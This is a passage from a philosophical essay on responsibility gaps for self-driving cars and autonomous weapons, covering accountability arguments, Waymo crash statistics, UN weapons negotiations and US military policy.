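- there are reasons to call on a particular person to do it;
- there is no other acceptable way to achieve the same purpose.

The last condition gives priority to funds and insurers. If a state compensates the families of the surrendering soldiers, no officer needs to, and the gap can stay unfilled. But a fund cannot apologise or explain, so it may still be right to ask the head of the army to face the families. Punishing her would be unjustified if she was careful, however much the families want it, because she has done nothing to deserve it.

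This list is hard to use for deciding whether a weapon is permissible, because the second condition assumes that the gap is unavoidable or worth allowing. Da Silva makes a good case for this assumption in medicine, where refusing to use the cancer program to avoid a gap would leave many people ill. Sparrow would reply that an army can avoid the gap by not sending the aircraft. If the Accountability Condition requires only that someone explain, apologise and pay, the army can meet it by making the right arrangements before the launch. But if it requires someone who deserves punishment for bombing the soldiers, those arrangements will not meet it, because no contract or law can make a person deserve punishment.

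## Weighing fewer deaths against accountability

An autonomous system might harm fewer people than soldiers or drivers would, even though no fund, contract or volunteer could give its victims everything we owe them. We would then face what Eggert calls the Reduction/Rectification Conflict, the choice between more harm with accountability and less harm without it. Her Rectificatory Imperative does not resolve this conflict, because it applies only when comparing worlds that are otherwise equal.

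Eggert does not claim to resolve the conflict, but she thinks it "would seem fetishistic" to prefer more harm just so that duties of repair have a firmer basis. Doing so would treat people as means of balancing moral accounts, whether by paying compensation or receiving it. It would also get our priorities backwards. We care whether a harm was a wrong because we care about people's rights, and the people who have those rights would rather not be harmed at all.

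This criticism applies to anyone who wants wrongs to happen so that we can put them right, but few defenders of accountability want that. Someone may prefer courts that allow appeals, even if a secret tribunal would convict slightly fewer innocent people, without hoping for wrongful convictions to overturn. But she might change her mind if the tribunal were far more accurate. The same may be true of accountability for deaths, in which case we need to know how much accountability would have to be worth to justify additional deaths.

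### How bad a missing culprit would have to be

Imagine that human drivers cause 100 deaths a year in some city, and that nobody is accountable for 20 of them. Self-driving cars would cause 60 deaths, with nobody accountable for 50. Count each death as 1, and let w be the extra badness, measured in deaths, of a death for which nobody is accountable. The total is 100 + 20w for the human drivers and 60 + 50w for the machines. The human drivers come out better only if:

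100 + 20w < 60 + 50w, so 40 < 30w, and w > 4/3.

The missing accountability would have to be worse than the death itself. One death with nobody accountable would count for more than 7/3 deaths with somebody accountable, so we should let accountable drivers kill two people to prevent one death for which nobody is accountable. That is very hard to believe. Few of us would accept more than twice the risk of being killed to make sure that somebody would be accountable for our death.

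In general, the human drivers come out better only if w is greater than the number of deaths the machines prevent divided by the number of unaccountable deaths they add. Even if nobody were accountable for any of the 60 deaths the machines cause, w would have to be more than 1. But if the machines caused 95 deaths, 85 of them with nobody accountable, they would prevent only 5 deaths and add 65 unaccountable ones. The human drivers would then come out better if w were more than 1/13, so someone who gives accountability modest weight could reasonably keep them.

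The sum simplifies by treating accountability as all or nothing. A fund might pay the 50 families even if nobody is to blame, and w should then cover only what they still lack. The sum also assumes that a death is no worse when somebody is at fault. Many people think a killing by a drunk driver is worse than a fatal accident, and if they are right, w might even be negative.

### Refusing to do the sum

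Someone who holds the Accountability Condition strictly will say that we should not be adding up deaths at all. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others who need organs. Murder is forbidden outright; if it were only a very bad outcome to be weighed against others, she could murder one person to prevent enough other murders. Likewise, a strict condition forbids people to use the machines even if 60 people would die instead of 100. Someone who obeys it can avoid Eggert's charge, since she can wish that fewer people had died and still think that using the machines was not a permissible way to save them.

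It is hard to say whom the prohibition protects. The surgeon's victim has an obvious complaint, but if self-driving cars lower every road user's risk of dying, each of them has a reason to want the cars, including those the cars will eventually kill. This cannot be a complete answer, because a national lottery that selected healthy people and took their organs might also lower everyone's risk, and most of us would still reject it. The lottery differs, however, because it sets out to kill the people it selects so that others can use their organs, while killing pedestrians is not the purpose of putting self-driving cars on the road.

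A defender of the condition could fall back on the version that only a catastrophe overrides. She would then have to explain why road crashes, which kill more than a million people a year worldwide, do not count as a catastrophe.

### Tolerance levels and the fairness of risk

Simpson and Müller agree with Sparrow that a lower death toll does not make killing in war permissible. But they think the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, not whether someone is responsible for every death.

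They begin with what they call a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system ought to reach. Their bridge, for example, might have to stand for 100 years, between −20 and 50 degrees Celsius, through earthquakes of up to 5.0 on the Richter scale, carrying vehicles of up to 5 tons. Whoever sets this level must weigh the cost of a stronger bridge against the value of having one, the expected losses from a collapse, and who would bear them. If the bridge collapses in conditions it ought to have withstood, somebody is to blame, perhaps an engineer who put too much sand in the concrete or an inspector who passed it. If it collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is to blame. Nobody was to blame for the collapse in the heavy rainfall, because rain expected only once in 300 years was beyond the tolerance level.

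With some products, we cannot tell from a single failure whether they meet the standard. Andy's hallucinations, for instance, do not show whether the anti-malarial drug exceeds its limit. We need figures for many patients to judge the drug, and we would need figures for many attacks to judge a weapon.

Simpson and Müller argue that public authorities should set a tolerance level for killer robots, engineers should build to it, and commanders should use the robots only in the conditions it covers. Anyone who fails in one of these tasks is to blame for the resulting deaths. If the level allows no mistaken attacks on non-combatants, someone is to blame for every such attack, unless they have an excuse. If it allows some, non-combatants may die with nobody to blame. In Thomson's terms, these deaths would infringe the victims' rights without violating them.

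There is a good argument for a strict level. Suppose country B sends robots to fight in country A. A's non-combatants bear a risk they never agreed to and seem to gain nothing from, so that B's soldiers can stay out of danger. Simpson and Müller compare this to a version of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only Toads have cars, and Rats, Badgers and Moles always walk. They say that in that world someone, usually a Toad, is to blame every time a pedestrian gets run over.

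To make the objection precise, they borrow a principle and two of the policies below from the philosopher James Lenman. His Precaution Thesis says that people who impose a risk must take reasonable precautions for the safety of *each* person affected, and be able to justify their actions to each of them. Reducing the total risk is not enough. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying.

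| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all 20 million | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they were before, for the sake of everyone else. Lenman thinks this is wrong. Policy G also favours some people over others, but nobody is worse off than under E, and half the population is safer. H would be fairer than G because it shares the risk equally, with the same number of expected deaths.

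Killer robots look like policy F because they seem to move risk from B's soldiers to A's non-combatants. Simpson and Müller reply that this compares the robots with peacetime, when in fact human soldiers already endanger the non-combatants. If a force that includes robots is less likely to kill non-combatants unjustly than an all-human force, the robots make them safer too, though B's soldiers gain more. Similarly, a dam that protects a valley from floods might burst, but the villagers still benefit if they are less likely to drown than before.

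The robots would then resemble policy G. No policy like H is available, because soldiers who are not on the battlefield cannot share its risks. Simpson and Müller think it would be horrendous to refuse to protect some people because we could not protect everyone equally, a principle that would have forbidden Oskar Schindler's rescues.

They conclude that a killer robot must meet two requirements, and that the more demanding of the two sets its tolerance level:

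- r2 must be lower than r1.
- r2 must be as low as is technologically feasible.

The first requirement is stricter than some theories of war, because it forbids an army to increase the danger to enemy civilians to protect its own soldiers. Simpson and Müller favour regulating killer robots over banning them. They expect robots to meet both requirements most easily in the air, under water, in space and on nearly uninhabited land. They also suggest a robot that patrols a border and attacks only armoured vehicles and artillery, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures.

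They consider two objections. The first is that people may feel a special horror at being hunted by a machine and may prefer a higher risk of death at human hands, just as some shoppers would rather pay a higher price than a lower one that includes tax. They allow that this aversion, if strong and widespread, might justify a strict tolerance level or even giving up the robots, but they expect it to fade, as reluctance to use supermarket self-checkouts did. The second is Sparrow's claim that robots fail to show their victims respect. They answer that conventions about respect also change with familiarity, and that few people now find artillery disrespectful.

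The comparison with self-checkouts is not very reassuring, because shoppers got used to the machines by using them, whereas people who live under armed robots may only get used to being afraid. Still, the main argument counts heavily against a strict Accountability Condition, and it does not depend on whether people get used to the robots. Suppose a prisoner of war can choose between human guards, who murder 1 prisoner in 1,000 and would be tried for it, and robot guards, which shoot 1 in 10,000 without anyone who could be tried. He has good reason to choose the robots, even if they shoot deliberately.

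His choice is easy because he knows that he will go to a prison camp either way, whereas non-combatants do not know whether there will be a war. Suppose robots cut a villager's risk of being unjustly killed in each war from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, but lead the government of B to fight three wars instead of one, because fewer of its soldiers will die. Her total risk rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.5 in 1,000. Simpson and Müller treat the danger of more frequent wars as a separate objection that their two requirements do not address, but it affects the risk that they ask her to accept.

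### The people who die instead

A lower total also doesn't show changes in who dies. Eggert points out that self-driving cars may save people whom drunk or tired drivers would have killed, but kill bystanders who would otherwise have survived. In the example of the city, perhaps only 15 of the people killed by human drivers would also be killed by the machines. The machines would then save 85 people and kill 45 who would have survived if humans had been driving.

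The family of one of these 45 can truthfully say that she would be alive if the city had kept its human drivers. That is terrible, but it does not show that anyone wronged her. The family of someone who drowns when a dam bursts may be able to say the same about the decision to build the dam. The city could have justified its decision to her if nobody could have known in advance who would die because of the change, and if the cars lowered her risk along with everyone else's.

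It could not do so if the new deaths fell on people it could have identified. Suppose the software often fails to recognise wheelchair users, putting them in more danger than before while everyone else is safer. This is policy F, and wheelchair users have a complaint even if a court punishes somebody for every crash. A weapon could similarly endanger farmers whose tools look like rifles. The requirement that r2 be lower than r1 therefore has to hold for each group of non-combatants, because an average could hide an increase for some of them.

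### Whether a gap can be a good thing

Some philosophers think responsibility gaps can have advantages. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) gives the example of a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. Even if she has good reasons for her choice, she may always feel that she failed the other patient. Following Bernard Williams, Danaher compares this to a conflict of desires rather than of beliefs. If you choose one holiday over another, you may go on wishing you had taken the one you gave up, whereas you stop believing that your wedding was on a Friday once you find out it was on a Saturday. He thinks moral conflicts are like conflicts of desire because people and values are not interchangeable.

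Danaher describes three ways to cope with such choices. We can persuade ourselves that there was no real conflict, which is comforting but dishonest. We can take responsibility, which is admirable but invites too much blame for decisions that had no good answer. Or we can let someone else decide, which moves the burden to them. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatising material so that users don't have to. A machine could decide without suffering, but we lose some of that benefit if we then look for a human to hold responsible. He therefore thinks we should sometimes accept that nobody is responsible, but only for tragic choices and only with systems we have good reason to rely on. He also warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves.

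Drawing lots would also spare us the burden, but Danaher thinks that some decisions, such as how to divide money among hospitals, should be based on reasons rather than chance. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci raises a more serious objection, that people do not lose any responsibility by delegating. On his view, if hospital managers would have to answer for a budget they drew up themselves, they must also answer for one they let a machine draw up. Danaher replies that two farmers can be right to send a dispute over a field to an arbitrator, whatever she decides, and are not responsible for her ruling. But the arbitrator is responsible for it, whereas the managers have found no one else to answer for the budget.

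Firms could also abuse the argument by calling any awkward decision tragic and blaming the outcome on software. Danaher would therefore require open discussion of whether a choice is really tragic before anyone delegates it, and he suggests insurance funds for unexpected harm. He has a harder time answering the objection that machines can make such choices more painful, because programmers must spell out the trade-offs. For example, designers of software that predicts reoffending have to choose between measures of fairness that cannot all be satisfied. Danaher says engineers could make a system as vague about its trade-offs as people often are. That might spare us some guilt, but it would also make an indefensible decision much easier to hide.

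Few road deaths result from tragic choices. Most human drivers who kill someone were speeding, drunk or not paying attention. The decision to bomb an arms factory with civilians nearby is more like the doctor's, but there the burden may do some good, because an officer who dreads living with the deaths has a reason to look for another way to destroy the factory.

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, offer an argument that applies beyond tragic choices. Suppose a government must choose whether officials or an AI system will decide who receives financial aid, and both would make the same errors equally often. If officials decide, some of them will be responsible for wrongly turning people away. This is bad for them because they may feel guilty or lose their jobs, and Mainz and colleagues think it is also bad for them in itself.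 Now suppose your daughter Anna and another woman, Dora, have killed each other in a fight. One of them attacked the other without justification, and only you will ever see the evidence of which one it was. You should still hope it was not Anna. If being responsible for wrongdoing makes a life go worse, there is a pro tanto reason to give the work to the AI system.

On this view, it does not matter whether the wrongdoers mind. Imagine two racists in a personnel department who reject black applicants, one with pleasure and the other out of habit. Mainz and colleagues think that replacing them with an AI system would be good even for the two racists.

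An obvious objection is that the machine also prevents people from being responsible for good decisions. Mainz and colleagues answer that wrongs often matter more. If a right decision were worth +10 to the person who made it and a wrong one −10, then making two right decisions would be as good as making three right decisions and a wrong one out of racial prejudice, since both add up to +20. Most of us would prefer the first. They add that even if the values were equal, people who got only 4 decisions in 10 right would average 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, which is worse than the zero they would score if a machine decided and they were not responsible. But people who got 9 in 10 right would average +8. With equal values, the argument therefore supports using machines only for tasks that people get wrong more often than right, and driving is not one of them.

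Mainz and colleagues also discuss doctors who might resent losing their work for their own moral good. They reply that they have identified only one reason among many, and that this reason could still hold even if acting on it would be wrong. They reply to retributivists that wrongdoers often suffer more than they deserve.

But none of this shows that the gap itself is good. You hope that Anna did nothing wrong, not that nobody is accountable for what happened. Similarly, a man who would have driven home drunk and killed a cyclist is better off if his car drives him, because it keeps him from doing wrong. He would benefit just as much if the manufacturer had to answer for every crash. Preventing such wrongs still counts in the comparison between the two kinds of driver, because many of the 80 accountable deaths in the city also leave someone who has to live with having killed through his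 own fault.

### How safe self-driving cars are

The best evidence about real machines comes from Waymo, which runs taxis without drivers. Waymo reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were in 0.67 crashes involving an injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. They were in about 3 crashes involving a serious injury or death, 95 per cent fewer than the estimated 58 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

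These figures include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault. Waymo bases the figures for human drivers on police records of passenger vehicle crashes in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human count of injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32 per cent that nobody reports to the police.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion. Self-driving companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal regulator, whereas human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By this measure, Waymo's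 driverless cars crashed 68 per cent less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (Axios, 2026) reports that injury crashes were 81 per cent rarer, which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

Carrier Management (2026) reports that the study compared 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles with crashes in about 222 billion miles of human driving. The driverless crash rate was lower than the human rate by 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. It was 4 per cent higher in Austin, but that figure is based on few crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that some of the variation may come from inconsistent judgements about which crashes people would report. Waymo's later figures for Austin, covering 21 million miles, show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes.

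In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president said that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". One limit is where they drive. The cities in the data get little snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo also cannot adjust the comparison for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. Another limit is that the comparison group includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Someone who would otherwise take a taxi with a sober driver may gain less safety, but there are no public figures on taxi drivers to show how much less.

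The results do not apply to other companies either. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers because no other company publishes adequate mileage figures. They mention an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 and a Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Deaths are also too rare for firm conclusions. In the United States, road deaths average a little more than one per 100 million miles driven, so at that rate we would expect only about three deaths in the distance Waymo's cars have covered.

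The figures are good enough, though, to show how much weight accountability would need. The assumption least favourable to the machines is that someone is accountable for every crash by a human driver and nobody for any crash involving a Waymo car. On the company's figures, the cars prevent 3.10 injury crashes per million miles and are involved in 0.67, for which nobody would be accountable. To justify keeping the human drivers, w would have to exceed 3.10 ÷ 0.67, or about 4.6. The 68 per cent reduction in the IIHS study gives 0.68 ÷ 0.32, or about 2.1. On both estimates, the lack of accountability would have to be more than twice as bad as the crash. The assumption is also much too harsh, because Teoh and colleagues found that the self-driving cars were seldom the striking vehicle or the main cause of a crash, so in many cases there is a human driver to blame.

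Passengers' added safety also does not appear to come at the expense of people outside the car. Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer with cyclists and 82 per cent fewer with motorcyclists. It does not give separate figures for children or wheelchair users, who might still be worse off.

### Why there are no such figures for weapons

Nobody can do the same calculation for an autonomous weapon. A car's record is its crashes divided by the miles driven, but it is unclear what to divide a weapon's mistakes by. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill civilians in 2 per cent of attacks and a robot does so in 1 per cent. If the soldiers make 1,000 attacks and the robot makes 5,000 because it is cheap to send, the soldiers make 20 such mistakes and the robot makes 50. The robot is then more dangerous to people living nearby, even though it is more reliable per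 attack.

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024) concludes that we should compare people who use autonomous weapons with people who use other weapons, for a particular task in a particular place, rather than compare a machine's reliability directly with a soldier's. According to the article, even a rifle has no single reliability figure, because it jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if a trained marine keeps it clean. Mistakes can also happen when a weapon works as designed. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the strongest source of radio waves, so if an officer fires it where there are civilian transmitters, it may predictably destroy one.

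Such comparisons would be hard to make even with good records. Simpson and Müller expect soldiers to learn quickly which camouflage works against a robot, and some to hide behind civilians, whereas pedestrians do not try to deceive a self-driving car. A weapon's record in one war may therefore be a poor guide to its performance in the next. Simpson and Müller call whether r2 is likely to be lower than r1 "a deep and difficult question" and note that experts disagree. The roboticist Ronald Arkin predicts that robots will do better than soldiers, while the computer scientist Noel Sharkey predicts that they will not.

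Armies also have less reason than car companies to publish what they know. American regulators require companies to report crashes, and Waymo wants passengers to trust it. An army that invokes military necessity can keep its mistakes secret, and after an attack it may be the only party able to say what its weapon was aiming at. To show that a weapon saves lives, someone would have to record every attack, establish who died and let outsiders check the results. Investigators need the same records to find out who was at fault. An army that does not keep them cannot show that its weapon reduced deaths, so it cannot defend the weapon by arguing that fewer deaths make up for the lack of accountability.

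## Pressure to deploy autonomous weapons

An army that cannot show that its autonomous weapons spare civilians may still argue that it has no choice but to use them. It may say that its soldiers will die or it will lose the war if it waits until it is settled who is accountable for the weapons. Sparrow expected this argument in 2007. The manager of the US Army's robot programme had assured him that a human operator would approve any decision to use lethal force. Sparrow agreed that this rule would avoid the accountability problem for a while, but he did not expect the rule to last.

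### Speed, jamming and rivals

Sparrow's doubts began with air combat, where fast, long-range missiles leave pilots less and less time to react. He thought they would eventually have less time than a human needs to make a decision. He also pointed out that an operator needs a communications link, which the enemy can jam and bad conditions can interrupt. If robots cannot fire without approval, an enemy who cuts the link disables all of them. Finally, weapons that wait for approval will tend to lose to weapons that don't, so once one state can do without human oversight, every other state has a powerful incentive to do the same.

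The war in Ukraine has confirmed what he said about jamming. Both armies jam the radio links of small attack drones, and both have fitted some drones with software that tracks a target the operator has picked and steers the drone over the last stretch after the signal drops. A person still chooses whom to attack, so this is not yet autonomised harming. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries video and commands and is immune to radio jamming. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag, but it keeps the operator in control. Jamming is therefore a reason to find an alternative to the radio link, and autonomy is only one option.

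The need for speed is a strong argument when a missile is about to hit a ship, but a much weaker one when an army is working through a list of buildings. Newsweek reported in November 2026, in *How Trump's Iran War Was Betrayed by AI*, that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A single team checking 1,000 targets in turn would have had 86 seconds for each, while fifty teams dividing the list would have had 72 minutes. The attacker, rather than the enemy, sets a pace like this by deciding how many buildings to hit in a day and how many people to employ to check them.

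Suppose two states would both be safer if neither had autonomous weapons, but each fears being the only one without them. Each will build them if it expects the other to, but both also have a reason to seek an agreement that each can check the other is keeping. A government that refuses to negotiate such an agreement has a weak case for building the weapons on the grounds that its rivals will not wait.

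### Whether necessity defeats the condition

Suppose missiles are approaching a frigate, and the captain switches the ship's guns to a mode that selects targets automatically. The guns destroy the missiles and also a rescue helicopter, and nobody is to blame for the helicopter. Someone who appeals to necessity might mean that the captain did nothing wrong, because saving her crew mattered more than having someone to answer for the guns' mistakes. Or they might mean that she acted wrongly, but that we cannot fairly blame her, because she had ten seconds to decide. Or they might accept that she should have left the guns off, and mean only that her crew would have died if she had obeyed the Accountability Condition.

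A captain with ten seconds to act may have an excuse for breaching the condition, but this gives governments little defence, because the ministry that bought the guns had years to think about who would be accountable for them. The appeal to an excuse also makes the original problem worse, since if the captain is excused, nobody is to blame for the breach either.

Whether necessity makes the breach permissible depends on how strict the condition is. We do not usually think an army may torture prisoners because it is losing, and the drafters of the laws of war already took military needs into account. A strict condition would likewise make no exception for necessity. Walzer, however, allows an exception to even the most basic rules in what he calls a supreme emergency, when a community faces imminent and catastrophic defeat. He thinks Britain may have been in that position when it began bombing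 German cities, but not when it continued later in the war. The intermediate version of the condition, which only a catastrophe overrides, has an exception of this kind. It might cover a people facing massacre, but not an army that wants to hit more targets per day.

If accountability is only a pro tanto reason, ordinary military advantage weighs against it too. But how much the advantage weighs depends on what the army is fighting for. An aggressor may need autonomous weapons to win, but that need gives it no moral reason to use them.

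### The officer who refuses the better weapon

A more troubling argument for deployment concerns the enemy's civilians rather than the army's own survival. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that refusing to use AI can also be a case of "dirty hands", philosophers' term for situations in which a leader does wrong to prevent something worse and must still answer for it. A commander may prefer a familiar human procedure to an AI system that is more precise and tightly constrained but less proven. In Filler's view, this choice does not keep her innocent, because she accepts harm she could have foreseen and avoided.

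In a hypothetical strike on a rocket launcher beside a market, a gun crew would probably kill six bystanders, while an autonomous weapon would probably kill two. If someone would be accountable for all six deaths but no one for either of the two, it would be right to prefer the gun crew only if having no one accountable for a death were worse than two more deaths. Few people would accept that, and an officer who insisted on the gun crew for the sake of accountability would owe the families of the four additional victims an explanation.

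The example assumes that the officer knows the two figures. Nobody has published such figures for autonomous weapons, and the figures for a "less proven" system are especially doubtful. Filler also holds that commanders must not use a system they cannot reliably understand in the conditions they face, and that a simpler, more predictable one may be preferable. The argument therefore has force only where a weapon is both more discriminating and well understood. Even then, the officer may be able to wait until the market closes before attacking the launcher.

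Filler does not believe that the officer has to choose between accountability and lives, and attributes any gap in accountability to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. On this view, a commander who sets the types of target and the limits of an attack has delegated only its execution. Filler compares the commander to a ship's captain who is asleep when her crew negligently cause a collision. The navy removes the captain from command because running a ship includes building a crew that acts responsibly without her. Removal is a real sanction and easier to justify than prison. But the captain loses her post because her crew were negligent, and there may be no similar negligence when an officer's weapon passed every test.

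Defenders of the condition should welcome one consequence of the idea of dirty hands, which is that necessity does not cancel what the army owes its victims. If using the machine leaves something to answer for even when it is the right choice, the army would still owe the victims an explanation and repair, just as Thomson's rescuers may break open the box but must then offer to pay for it.

### What states have agreed about accountability

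In 2019, the states that belong to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One principle is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The convention's expert group had accepted this point a year earlier. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* (McDougall, 2019) remarks that the group could agree on little else at the time.

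The December 2025 version of the expert group's negotiating text repeats the principle and applies it to the weapon's whole life cycle. States, parties to a conflict and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" under international law for their decisions about these weapons.

A government could read this as a demand not to use a weapon unless people stay accountable for what it does, which would be close to the Accountability Condition. It could also read this as an assurance that people always stay accountable, in which case every weapon meets the condition. The word "remain" fits the second reading better. The text also refers to people's *decisions*, so a state whose aircraft bombed surrendering soldiers could say that it is accountable for the decision to launch and has therefore complied.

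Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, argued for the more demanding reading, telling the expert group that accountability can be meaningful only if human control is meaningful too. Turkey took the opposite position on the group's final report, adopted in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, it said the report's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control over a weapon.

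By then the text had become weaker. The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had cut it heavily on the last day of the September talks. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), which relays the story for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says they removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that people review AI-selected targets before an attack. Each country had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) gives the same account of the rule on reviewing targets. These requirements would have given the principle on accountability much of its content, because an officer can foresee more of what a predictable weapon will do, and someone who has reviewed a target can later explain why it looked legitimate.

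The convention's review conference in November 2026 then had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a majority of governments thought the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting, and that campaigners counted 98 states as supporting a binding agreement or open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons. The convention works by consensus, so either country could block the others.

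In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the final night, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

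Russia and the United States each resisted talks that might have bound the other, which weakens the excuse that rivals will not wait, at least when either of them offers it. None of this changes whether it is wrong to use a weapon that nobody can be held accountable for.

### American policy

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was updated in January 2023. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that an official called the update "a clarification, not a major change", and that the directive still aimed to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by commanders and operators. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. An officer might satisfy it by judging where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets.

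On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The aim is to adopt AI systems deliberately while respecting the chain of command. The deadline was 3 September, but Tan reports that the government had not published a new version by late that month. The American senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. He credited the existing directive with keeping weapons within a defined area and ensuring that people can shut them off.

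Some senators want to put such safeguards into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's version of the 2026 defence bill would have forbidden the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgement, though the bill did not define what counted as appropriate. It would also have required the Pentagon to report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons.

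The Pentagon is reorganising to field autonomous weapons faster. At the end of September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) explains that the command is meant to remedy a purchasing system that has not kept up with the technology. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the command's planners had received near-term deadlines. A single command could make accountability easier by giving Congress one officer to question. But deadlines for fielding weapons also give that officer a reason to cut testing short, which would leave the officer accountable for weapons whose behaviour is less well understood.

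### A ban, or a change in the criminal law

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against these weapons, makes a legal version of Sparrow's argument that does not depend on the machine having aims of its own. Kuwali summarises it in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*: a prosecutor must usually prove that the accused had a guilty state of mind, which is difficult when the weapon's choices are unpredictable or opaque. As a result, civilians could die unjustly with no human being criminally liable.

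In a 2015 report also called *Mind the Gap*, written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, the organisation added that suing would not help much. American law shields the military and its contractors from many such claims, and victims abroad can seldom afford to sue. The report concluded that states should ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* said the expert group's final report, despite its omissions, was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

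McDougall, an international criminal lawyer who has represented Australia in negotiations over war crimes, accepts much of this account of the law. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the crime of attacking civilians requires that the accused meant to attack them, and recklessness is not enough. An officer who orders 5,000 attacks may be almost certain that some will go wrong, but she does not intend to attack the people who die in them.

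An operator who deliberately gives an autonomous weapon unlawful targets can already be guilty of a war crime. A commander who keeps using a weapon after learning that it attacks indiscriminately can probably be guilty of one too. Other lawyers have proposed new offences to cover more cases, such as negligently buying or authorising a weapon that later kills civilians. McDougall replies that the gap would remain whenever everyone had made the proper checks.

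But she denies that the gap is a reason for a ban. International criminal law normally punishes what another part of international law already forbids, and every war crime in the court's statute that concerns a particular weapon rests on an earlier prohibition. Forbidding a weapon because nobody could be convicted for its effects would reverse this order. She thinks the same reasoning would also lead to a ban on human soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians unlawfully without anyone being criminally responsible. And if states want someone to be liable, they can change the law. But they first have to decide whether they can tolerate the risk that a weapon will kill civilians unlawfully even when everyone has taken due care.

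This is a good reply to Human Rights Watch to the extent that the organisation's case depends on gaps in current law. It does not answer Sparrow, who requires someone who would deserve the punishment, and McDougall notes the objection that new offences would create scapegoats. Sparrow can also resist the comparison with human soldiers, because his condition concerns what is *typically* possible, and there is typically someone to put on trial when a soldier shoots a prisoner.

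### Three strikes that people ordered

How often armies hold anyone accountable is a separate question. On 3 October 2015, the crew of an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew were looking for a building that the Taliban had seized. The coordinates they had received led them to an open field, so they picked a large building nearby that seemed to fit the description. The medical charity had given the American military the hospital's position days earlier, and its staff telephoned during the attack to try to stop it.

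The US military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures including reprimands and removal from command. None faced a criminal trial. The military's investigators found breaches of the laws of war but no war crime, on the grounds that nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The charity asked for an independent inquiry but did not get one.

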